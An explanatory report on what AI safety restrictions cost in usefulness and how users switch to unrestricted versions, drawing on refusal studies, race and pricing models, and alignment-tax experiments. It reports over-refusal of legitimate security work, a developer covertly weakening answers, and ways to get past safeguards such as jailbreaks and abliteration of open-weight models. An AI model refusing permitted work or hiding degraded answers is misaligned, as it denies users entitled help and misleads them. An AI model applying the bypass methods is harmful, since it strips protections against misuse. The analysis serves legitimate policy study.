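# Safety restrictions on AI systems: what they cost in usefulness and the demand they create for unrestricted versions

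## Kinds of restriction and kinds of unrestricted version

Companies that develop AI systems limit what those systems will do, mainly to keep people from using them for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or abuse. A capability restriction is any limit that a developer places on what a deployed system can or will do for a given user. Restrictions also get in the way of legitimate work, and some of the people who run into them look for an unrestricted version, which is an official or unofficial version with fewer limits than the one offered to the general public. Most of these versions still have some limits. Displacement is the movement of users from the restricted system to an unrestricted version. If enough of the people who intend misuse move, the restriction may make the system much less useful while preventing little harm.

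### One request, two purposes

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announces a programme for security professionals, uses the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" to illustrate the difficulty. A programmer wants a list of flaws to repair, while an attacker who has pasted in somebody else's code wants the same list in order to break in. The right answer is the same for both, and the text doesn't show who owns the code or how the list will be used, which is the information needed to tell them apart. The attacker can also easily add "I own this code".

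A capability is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Knowing how a toxin enters a cell is an example, since a drug designer and a poisoner need the same facts. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups when it decides what its model Claude Fable 5 should block. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. Benign uses include debugging and reading system logs. The two groups in between are high-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems with the client's permission), and low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly reachable systems. According to Anthropic, whether work in the high-risk group is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorisation.

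Models that judge requests by their wording make mistakes in both directions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students had typed while defending live computer networks in an American college competition, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague, generic answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. When students said they had authorisation, the models refused 21.8% of requests, compared with 11.6% when they did not. Removing the claim from the same requests lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these percentages do not describe current models. There is still reason to distrust a claim of authorisation, because attackers make it too.

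*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error in OpenAI's model o3. The paper compares the model's responses to two requests for the same electrical specifications for setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave a complete answer when the request was phrased as an engineering calculation, but refused when it was phrased as "tell me how to".

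Stating the purpose of a request does not resolve the problem either. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version. Its score multiplies helpfulness by safety, so an unsafe answer earns zero however useful it is. The best model averaged 0.56 out of 1, and the average across all models was 0.42. Malicious requests lower those averages because there is little safe help to give, but the ambiguous requests alone averaged only 0.48. According to the AI model that graded the answers, most of the shortfall on ambiguous requests came from answers that gave away too much, not from excessive caution.

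### Where restrictions act

Who can undo a restriction depends mainly on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. The weights of a closed model stay on servers its developer controls, and users reach the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it and for what, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model.

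Developers can restrict a model from the start by leaving material out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained fairly small models (6.9 billion parameters) on text filtered to remove documents containing biological terms on a blocklist. The stricter version of the filter removed about 8% of the documents. The models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, with no observed loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge through further training (fine-tuning) on 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. The models largely resisted relearning it for 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred.

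Undoing this kind of restriction therefore requires the model's weights, the missing text and a substantial training run. It is easier to supply the missing information in the conversation, for instance through a search tool, and O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use it there. None of their defences withstood fine-tuning and retrieval together.

Filtering may also become more exact. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This suppressed medical ability, their stand-in for a dangerous one, just as much while harming other abilities less. Whether filtering can work for cybersecurity is less clear, since attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list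 this as an open question. They also note that developers often do not publish how much data they filtered. A user who gets a poor answer from a filtered model sees no sign that the gap is deliberate.

Later in training, developers teach the model to refuse. In the older method, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, the model learns either to comply fully or to decline, depending on the apparent intent of the request. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe-completions, a method that judges the model's answer rather than the user's intent. Each training answer receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A full answer that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, a bare refusal gets little, and a safe partial answer or a useful alternative gets more. Users can see an outright refusal but may well not recognise a partial answer,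 since they would have to know what was missing. Anyone with modest skill can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Only the developer can reverse the training of a closed model, though a user may get past it for a while with a jailbreak, a prompt that works around the safeguards.

A classifier is a smaller automated system, separate from the model, that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The developer can retune or remove a classifier without changing the model. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs an open-weight model at home can also trivially switch off an external filter.

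A developer can tell users about the intervention or hide it from them, and Anthropic has done both. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it notified users if safeguards on cybersecurity or biology diverted their request. But it deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without notifying users. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and the company agreed to make the safeguard visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

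Developers can also remove a feature outright. An app might drop image generation or romantic role-play for every user. People who used the feature notice at once, and if the product is closed, only the company can bring it back.

The remaining restrictions depend on who the user is. Age limits rely on a birth date or an identity check. Governments can impose limits by country or nationality. On 12 June 2026 the United States applied export controls to Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls.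 Limits by profession or customer rely on a list of approved users. In late June OpenAI offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers whom the Trump administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). People excluded by any of these limits generally know it. They cannot remove the limit, but they can sometimes get around it with a borrowed account or a false location.

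### Three kinds of lost usefulness

A restriction can make a model worse at a task. The alignment tax is the performance a model loses because its developer made it safer. For example, a model might solve fewer ordinary mathematics problems after safety training than before. With data filtering, the loss can be partly intentional. O'Brien and colleagues used harmless test questions chosen because they are close to dangerous knowledge, so a low score suggests that the model is safer but also that it is less useful to a virology student.

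In other cases the system has the ability but declines to use it. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. In the study by Campbell and colleagues, the models refused 43.8% of students' requests for help with system hardening, which means tightening a computer's settings against attack. When a classifier blocks a harmless request, the error is called a false positive. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that a new classifier on Fable 5 would flag more routine debugging than the old one had. Developers deliberately accept some of both kinds of error as a safety margin. Over-refusals and false positives look much alike to a user, and software that calls Fable 5 receives the same "refusal" signal for both. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a second field distinguishes them by naming the classifier responsible.

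A fallback sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. For example, someone who asks Fable 5 to help build an exploit may get a reply from the older Claude Opus 4.8, labeled with that model's name. The user loses some quality, and the loss is hard to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different and may not have been equally hard, so the five-point gap does not measure how much quality is lost through the fallback.

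These losses need different remedies. Granting permission lets the system do what it had been refusing to do, and can restore access to the stronger model instead of the fallback. It doesn't help if the model never learned the subject.

### Where dissatisfied users go

The nearest alternative is an official permissive tier, a version with fewer limits that the developer offers to people it has vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same prompt at two levels of access. The prompt asks for working code to demonstrate a published flaw in a widely used web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the exploit because OpenAI has vetted the user. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.5-Cyber, its most permissive version, is not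 meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse less often. This is good evidence that the ordinary version has abilities that its restrictions block. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a comparable programme, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

Others switch to a rival's model with fewer limits, which works only if that model can do the task. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic then reported that, in its own tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same ones. Anthropic had an interest in that result because the government was treating the bypass as a national security matter. But the company also applies this reasoning when designing its safeguards. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely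 available models cannot find, and is less strict about the rest.

Another option is a modified open-weight model, often advertised as "uncensored". The weights are public and determine everything the model does, including when it refuses, so a person who has the file can change them until the refusals stop. One way is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. Another is abliteration, which alters the weights directly to remove the model's capacity to refuse. This used to require an expert, but WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* describes a free tool, Heretic, that needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes. Thousands of modified models are already in circulation, and most users need only download one.

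The original developer cannot see or reverse any of this. Z.ai, a Chinese company with open-weight models, can guard the service it hosts, but that protection disappears when someone runs the weights on their own hardware, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* observes. Users do give up some capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models about a year behind the best closed ones, based on 2025 data, and removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities. Abliteration also does not add knowledge that the developer left out of the training data.

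A criminal service sells access to an AI system for purposes that legitimate providers forbid. The seller may run a modified open-weight model or pass requests to a commercial one through a jailbreak, and the buyer often can't tell which. The buyer pays mostly for convenience, since somebody else has done the modifying and provides the hardware.

The last route is stolen or leaked access. A thief who uses another customer's password or access key gets that customer's version of the model, and the customer is billed and blamed for what the thief does. If the account is an ordinary one, the classifiers still apply, but the thief can stay anonymous or get round a nationality restriction. An account in a permissive tier is worth much more to a thief. OpenAI now requires individual users of its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account security, with an alternative for organisations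 that already have phishing-resistant sign-in. A leak of the weights themselves would be more serious than a stolen account, because it would turn a closed model into an open-weight one that runs without its classifiers and that the developer can't take back.

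## What economic theory predicts about restrictions and substitutes

How much harm a restriction prevents depends on what people can use instead and how easily they can get it. Philosophers and economists studied parts of this question long before companies sold chatbots, sometimes in work on laser printers or bootleg whiskey. Their theories lead to different conclusions about whether restrictions are worth having, but together they show that the most important quantities are how many people switch and how good the substitute is.

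### Stunting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a stark version of the trade-off in *Superintelligence* (2014). His term "stunting" means limiting an AI's intellectual abilities or the information it can reach, for instance by running it on slow hardware. A summary of the book from the IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technologies, lists stunting as one of four methods of "capability control", along with boxing (confining the system), designing its incentives, and setting tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious.

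Stunting an AI, or limiting its capabilities, makes it both safer and less useful, because its general intelligence is the source of both the danger and the value. It is hard to choose how much to stunt it. A participant in *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, recounts his point that the AI has to be useful yet unable to keep improving itself. There may be no level of stunting that comfortably meets both requirements.

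Bostrom worried about an AI that acts against people on its own initiative, whereas the restrictions on today's products are mostly meant to stop people from misusing them. To do that, developers can block particular subjects without making the whole system less intelligent, so safety need not reduce usefulness as much as stunting would. But the danger now comes from users, who can switch to another product.

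*Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading group notes, suggests that controlling an AI's capability helps for a while, much as slowing down research does, because an unconstrained AI may overtake the controlled one as soon as somebody else is less careful. The notes add that this might be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one.

### Competition between developers

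In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the worry about less careful rivals as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety means less progress, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

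A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s·e* to it, so its expected gain is ε·*s·e*/μ. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*e·n*). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*.

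The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 1, meaning skill and recklessness can add equally to a team's score.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

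Information about capabilities also increases the danger, which surprised the researchers. When capabilities are public, the leading team chooses its safety level according to the size of its lead, so a close race is dangerous. That result may depend on how the race is set up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which presents a more recent model, cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms advancing toward a rising safety threshold. In that work, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

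The race model has no customers, so applying it to a product that can lose them requires care. A company whose restrictions annoy people loses some revenue, and perhaps some of its ability to pay for its next AI model, whereas the runner-up in the race loses everything. The pressure to cut safety is therefore weaker than the race model suggests. However, the race model counts only the winner's safety, while someone planning misuse can choose any product that is good enough for the purpose. If four out of five developers are careful and the fifth sells an adequate AI model without restrictions, the fifth developer's choice may matter most.

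Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave as the race models predict, though it comes from a very artificial setting. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put recruited participants in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind made participants more likely to choose the unsafe option. Raising the maximum private risk from 0.6 to 0.9 did not significantly change how often participants chose it. The participants were members of the public playing a game, so the result is weak evidence about companies, which have lawyers to advise them and reputations to protect.

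Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a breakthrough in safety. The researchers assume that each level of safety has a maximum performance that a company can reach. A breakthrough lets the company keep its performance and face less risk, but it also lets the company build something more powerful at the old level of risk, and a company with rivals has a reason to do that. The researchers call this risk compensation.

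If a developer made its classifiers much more accurate, it could block more misuse, or it could release a more capable model and let through as much misuse as before. Customers would probably reward the second choice.

In this model, risk compensation stops at the boundary where further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. A company already there can't convert safety into performance, so any safety improvement reduces risk. An odd implication, according to Modeling Cooperation, is that small safety improvements may do the most good among companies that care little about safety, since they are already at the boundary. The model doesn't account for safety improvements that might help researchers push the boundary outward. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study a similar competition in which developers split their spending between safety and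 performance, and ask how the price of computing power changes the split.

Customers can also pay for safety, although all of these models assume it is a burden in the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents, so an agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and takes sales from the others. Competition therefore generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit.

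This is a useful correction, but it applies to a different kind of harm. Tsoy sets catastrophic risks aside and assumes that more safety investment never makes the model less useful, which leaves out the loss of usefulness that matters most here. The travel agency also suffers from its own chatbot's mistakes, but when someone uses an AI system to harm another person, the victim is usually not a customer of either company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are delayed, spread across many people or hard to trace.

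Developers may not be weighing safety against usefulness at all. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two cases where the trade-off is a good description. In one, the developer shares the safety advocate's views but is rushed by a competitor. In the other, it agrees to changes up to some total loss of usefulness and lets the advocate choose them. In both cases, the developer adopts the measures that reduce the most risk for the usefulness lost.

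If the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the developer has reason to adopt whatever satisfies them. A visible restriction could then survive even if most misusers moved to another model, because those groups see the refusal but not where the user went afterwards.

### Selling a deliberately weakened version

Firms also weaken products for reasons unrelated to safety. Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) examined manufacturers that deliberately damage part of their output so that they can charge different customers different prices. University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes the classic case. In 1990 IBM introduced a laser printer that was much cheaper than its existing one and half as fast. *PC Magazine* discovered that the two printers were identical except for a few extra chips that slowed the cheaper one down.

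A made-up example shows how this can raise profit. A firm with no production costs has ten business customers, who would each pay $100 for a fast printer and $50 for a slow one, and ten households, who would each pay $40 and $35. If the firm sells only the fast printer, its best price is $100, which brings in $1,000 from the businesses and nothing from the households. Now it adds the slow printer at $35. A business would gain $15 of surplus by buying the slow printer, so the firm has to cut the price of the fast one to $85 to keep businesses from switching. It now takes $850 from the businesses and $350 from the households, for a total of $1,200. The businesses pay less, the households have printers, and the firm earns more. Economists call a change that leaves some people better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement, and Deneckere and McAfee showed that damaging a product can produce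 one.

Selling a weakened version works only if the damage bothers high-paying customers more than others. If everybody valued the slow printer at half as much as the fast one, the firm could charge households only $20 for it and would have to cut the fast printer's price to $70. Its revenue would be $900, less than it earned with one version. McAfee (2007) proves in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that when both versions cost the same to make, adding a weakened version never increases profit if every customer values it at the same fraction of the full one. The most profitable approach is to keep the basic functions and remove what high-paying customers want. Airlines used to do this by requiring a Saturday-night stay for discount fares, which business travellers hated but holidaymakers hardly noticed.

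Firms make models restricted by refusals or classifiers in a similar way to the slow printer, and Anthropic's pair of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 comes close to this pattern.

The analogy doesn't hold for deciding who gets the full version. IBM doesn't need to know anything about its customers, because those who need speed will pay for it. Price would be a poor way for an AI developer to choose, because a ransomware gang might pay more for help with hacking than a hospital's security team could. The developer has to vet people instead, which favors those who can prove who they are and what they do. A student or an independent researcher may have an excellent use for the full model but no institution to vouch for them.

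In the printer market, the customers who mind the restriction most upgrade, and the firm earns more from them. Under vetting, an applicant the developer turns down can't upgrade at any price, so the developer may lose the customer to a competitor or to a modified model. Competition also makes a restriction harder to keep in place. McAfee points out that if weakening a product saves no money, a competitive market would offer only the full version. A developer can keep a restriction more easily if it is ahead of its rivals, or if they have the same restriction.

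Whether ordinary users gain or lose also depends on what the developer would otherwise have released. They gain from the restricted model if the public would have received nothing, as households did from the slow printer, but legitimate users lose if everyone would have received the full model.

Some buyers repair damaged goods. Sharp sold a DVD player that could play European discs, but the plastic cover on its remote control hid the necessary button. Enthusiasts restored the feature by cutting a hole in the cover. People who remove the refusals from an open-weight model do much the same thing, since the ability is already in the model.

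A hosted model is more like a parcel service, whose customers can't do anything about a parcel held in its warehouse. To test a rumour that FedEx deliberately delays its cheaper two-day parcels, McAfee sent a two-day parcel and a faster one to each of four destinations at the same time. According to FedEx's records, it held three of the four two-day parcels in Los Angeles for a day before sending them on.

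### Copy protection and Prohibition

Older restrictions give some idea of what happens when people can get a forbidden or unprotected version of a product elsewhere. Record companies once sold downloads with digital rights management (DRM), software that limited copying. It inconvenienced paying customers who wanted to move songs between devices, while people who downloaded pirated copies avoided it.

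In *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management*, Vernik, Purohit and Desai (2011) use a theoretical model, without sales data, to argue that removing DRM could reduce piracy. In their model, unprotected downloads compete harder with CDs, prices fall, and some people who would have pirated the music buy it instead. The record company doesn't necessarily benefit, since lower prices can cost it more than the new customers bring in. *Don't think twice, it's all right* (2010), a marketing study, also concludes that dropping DRM raises demand for legal music and what people are willing to pay for it.

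*Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) uses sales figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists. The record company EMI removed DRM, which restricts copying, from its whole catalogue in 2007, and the other three major companies finished doing so in 2009. Zhang compared changes in the sales of similar albums with and without the restriction. Removing it raised digital sales by 10% overall. Sales of lower-selling albums rose by 30%, while those of top-selling albums did not rise.

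Zhang finds no evidence that less piracy explains the increase in sales. She thinks easier sharing helped listeners discover obscure music. Some artists had albums with both EMI and another company, and when EMI dropped DRM, sales of their lesser-known albums at the other company rose too, even though those albums still had DRM. Niche albums in jazz and classical music, which people pirated less, gained more than those in hip hop. The study is good evidence that a restriction can suppress legitimate use, particularly of things outside the mainstream, but it doesn't measure how many people a restriction drives to illicit copies.

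Evidence from the American ban on alcohol, in force from 1920 to 1933, points the other way. There were no official records of drinking, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. By their estimate, it fell to about 30% of its pre-ban level, then climbed back to 60–70% within several years. Despite a large illegal market, people still drank less than before the ban.

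Illegal alcohol during Prohibition was expensive and sometimes poisonous, while a pirated song was free, sounded the same as a copy-protected one and was more convenient. An AI restriction should therefore work more like Prohibition if unrestricted versions are poor or hard to get, and more like copy protection if anyone can download a good one.

Later work makes the Prohibition result less secure. *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) concludes that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Possible explanations are that drinkers were not very sensitive to price, that the ban made alcohol more attractive, or that illegal suppliers evaded taxes and regulations so cheaply that prices didn't rise much. Existing data give some support to the last explanation. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) uses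 state-level data and finds that state bans had little effect on deaths from cirrhosis, though the national ban reduced them by perhaps 10–20%. These deaths are an awkward measure of drinking because they can drop soon after people stop but take years to rise after people start.

A restriction can also change what people use, even as total use falls. Bootleggers preferred spirits to beer because spirits are easier to hide. The Cato Institute, a think tank that argues against prohibitions, reports that beer prices rose by more than 700% while spirits prices rose by only 270%, and that consumption of spirits increased in absolute terms. The AI equivalent would be a person who wants a little more latitude than the ordinary product gives and ends up using a modified model that refuses nothing.

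Another reason for caution in applying the alcohol figures to AI is that the restrictions have different aims. A law meant to reduce drinking in general partly succeeds if consumption falls by a third, but an AI restriction is usually aimed at a small number of dangerous people, and stopping a third of them might achieve little if the most capable remain.

### How much harm does a restriction avert?

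The figures that follow are invented, to illustrate how the quantities fit together. Suppose that a restriction completely stops would-be misusers who stay with the restricted model, and that a share *s* of them switch to a substitute. The substitute is *r* times as capable, and harm is proportional to capability. The switchers then cause *s·r* of the harm that would have happened without the restriction, so

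share of harm averted = 1 − *s·r*.

If 60% switch and the substitute is half as capable, the restriction averts 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of the harm. If 90% switch and the substitute is 90% as capable, it averts only 19%. The later evidence on modified open-weight models helps answer the empirical question of how good the substitutes for today's models are.

Legitimate users lose the share of their requests that the developer blocks, multiplied by the gap in value between the blocked model and the next best one they can use. If the developer blocks 5% of their requests, and they have the same substitute as misusers, they lose 2.5% of the model's value in the first case, where the gap is 50%, and 0.5% in the second, where it is 10%. A good substitute reduces both the harm a restriction averts and the value legitimate users lose, so a restriction that averts only 19% of harm might still be worth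 having.

Misusers and legitimate users often have different substitutes. A company may forbid its staff to run a modified model from an unknown source, but a criminal has no such rule. In about the worst combination, misusers can get a model that is 90% as capable while legitimate users have to settle for one that is half as useful, and the restriction then averts 19% of the harm and loses 2.5% of the value. The estimate also treats all requests as equally valuable, but the blocked ones may be the reason a security professional uses the model.

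Legitimate customers may also be slower to switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) infers substantial switching costs because users keep paying several times the price of open models for closed ones. It adds that downloadable models don't suit customers who need a supplier they can hold to account. Criminals presumably don't need such a supplier, so the share of ordinary customers who leave would be a poor estimate of *s*.

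Restrictions do not necessarily push everyone to a substitute. *Safer Driving for a Price*, a randomised trial with 203 Kenyan minibuses, tested whether drivers who were offered an incentive to drive safely would compensate by speeding when nobody was monitoring them. Speeding fell by 29%, with little displacement to other times or places, though the improvement faded quickly. Minibus drivers responding to an incentive differ greatly from hackers responding to a refusal, but the trial shows that displacement can be small.

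*s* should measure the share of harm that switchers would have caused, not their share of misusers. If 60% of misusers switch but those people would have caused 90% of the harm, *s* is 0.9. With a substitute half as capable, the restriction then averts 55% of the harm, rather than the 70% implied by counting people. Counting people seems likely to overstate the harm averted, since skilled and determined people have the most reason to look for an alternative.

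The assumption that harm is proportional to capability is also rough. Writing a convincing scam email doesn't take the best model, so a substitute with half the capability may do it just as well. The effective value of *r* is then 1, and with 60% switching, the restriction averts 40% of the harm. For a task that only the strongest models can manage, a substitute that is 90% as capable might fail every time, and the restriction would avert all the harm until a better substitute appeared. That delay helps if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses an attacker would exploit.

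The formula also leaves out monitoring, which a developer can do on its own service but not on a downloaded model. Suppose that without the restriction, the developer would have stopped 30% of the harm by spotting misuse and closing accounts, leaving 70%. If the restriction leads 90% of misusers to move to a downloaded model that is 90% as capable, 81% of the original harm remains, so the restriction increases harm. If 60% move to a model half as capable, 30% remains, which is a large improvement.

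The 30% has to be harm that the developer actually prevented. Monitoring also displaces misusers, because those whose accounts the developer closes can download a model. If they move to a rival's hosted service instead, the rival can choose to monitor for misuse there.

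## Laboratory tests of what safety measures cost in performance

Researchers can measure how much usefulness a safety measure takes away by testing the same model with and without it. These tests involve no customers or rivals, but they provide a figure for the loss, which economic models can only assume. The loss varies greatly. One crude kind of safety training halved a model's scores on reasoning tests. A better method from 2026 barely lowered such scores, but it made the models refuse more harmless requests.

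### Losses in reasoning

Askell and colleagues first studied the alignment tax in 2021, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In 2022 OpenAI's researchers found that training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human feedback lowered its scores on some standard language tests. They recovered much of the loss by mixing text from the original training data into the later training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues then studied the problem more broadly and found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models, which means combining the weights of different versions, was the most effective remedy, though a slight loss remained.

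Recent work focuses on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) measures how much their reasoning scores drop after safety training.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this drop in s1.1-32B, an open-weight reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it in five passes over 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a response. The responses in one dataset were a short, fixed line of thought followed by a refusal, while those in the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They then tested the model on two sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts.

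| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training in reasoning | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After training in reasoning | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by seven points and removed about half of the harmful answers.

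Training on short refusals also lowered the GPQA scores of two other reasoning models, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, by about 15 points each. With SafeChain training, DeepSeek32B lost only one point, while LIMO32B lost eight and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Huang and colleagues give an example of s1.1-32B also becoming less capable without becoming safer. They asked it for "the f word" in Spanish, a request they wanted it to refuse. The original model worked out the right word. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

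Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors and included no mathematics or science problems to maintain the model's skills. A model trained only on short, near-identical chains of reasoning probably learns to reason briefly about everything. Later researchers got better results, and a developer with more time could do so too.

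*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods, including SafeChain and ThinkSafe, on five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With SafeChain, the model imitates a larger model's responses. With ThinkSafe, it imitates safe responses that it wrote earlier, when the researchers instructed it to refuse harmful requests.

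The third method, their own, is called OPSA. It uses two copies of the model. The "teacher" sees each request with an added instruction, which tells it to refuse if the request is harmful and to help if it is harmless. The "student" sees only the request and writes an answer. At each token of the answer, the training moves the student's probabilities for the next token, *p*S, towards the teacher's, *p*T. It does so by reducing a measure of how much they differ,

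*D* = Σ *p*T(*v*) log [*p*T(*v*) / *p*S(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every possible token *v*. (In practice, Fu and colleagues mix this measure with its reverse.) *D* is zero where the two copies agree, so the training changes little there. They disagree mainly in the first ten or so tokens, where the student starts either to comply, with a word such as "Sure", or to refuse. Imitating a whole response, by contrast, adjusts the model on every token, including the many that have nothing to do with safety.

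The table shows the results of Fu and colleagues. Reasoning includes mathematics, science and programming, and the last three rows show averages across the five models.

| Measure | Original | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% | 39.1% | 44.3% | 48.0% |
| Reasoning, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% | 66.3% | 67.8% | 72.0% |
| Reasoning, Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 86.6% |
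| Reasoning, R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning, R1-Distill-8B | 73.0% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Reasoning, average | 68.3% | 63.8% | 64.8% | 67.9% |
| Harmful answers, average | 54.1% | 41.3% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
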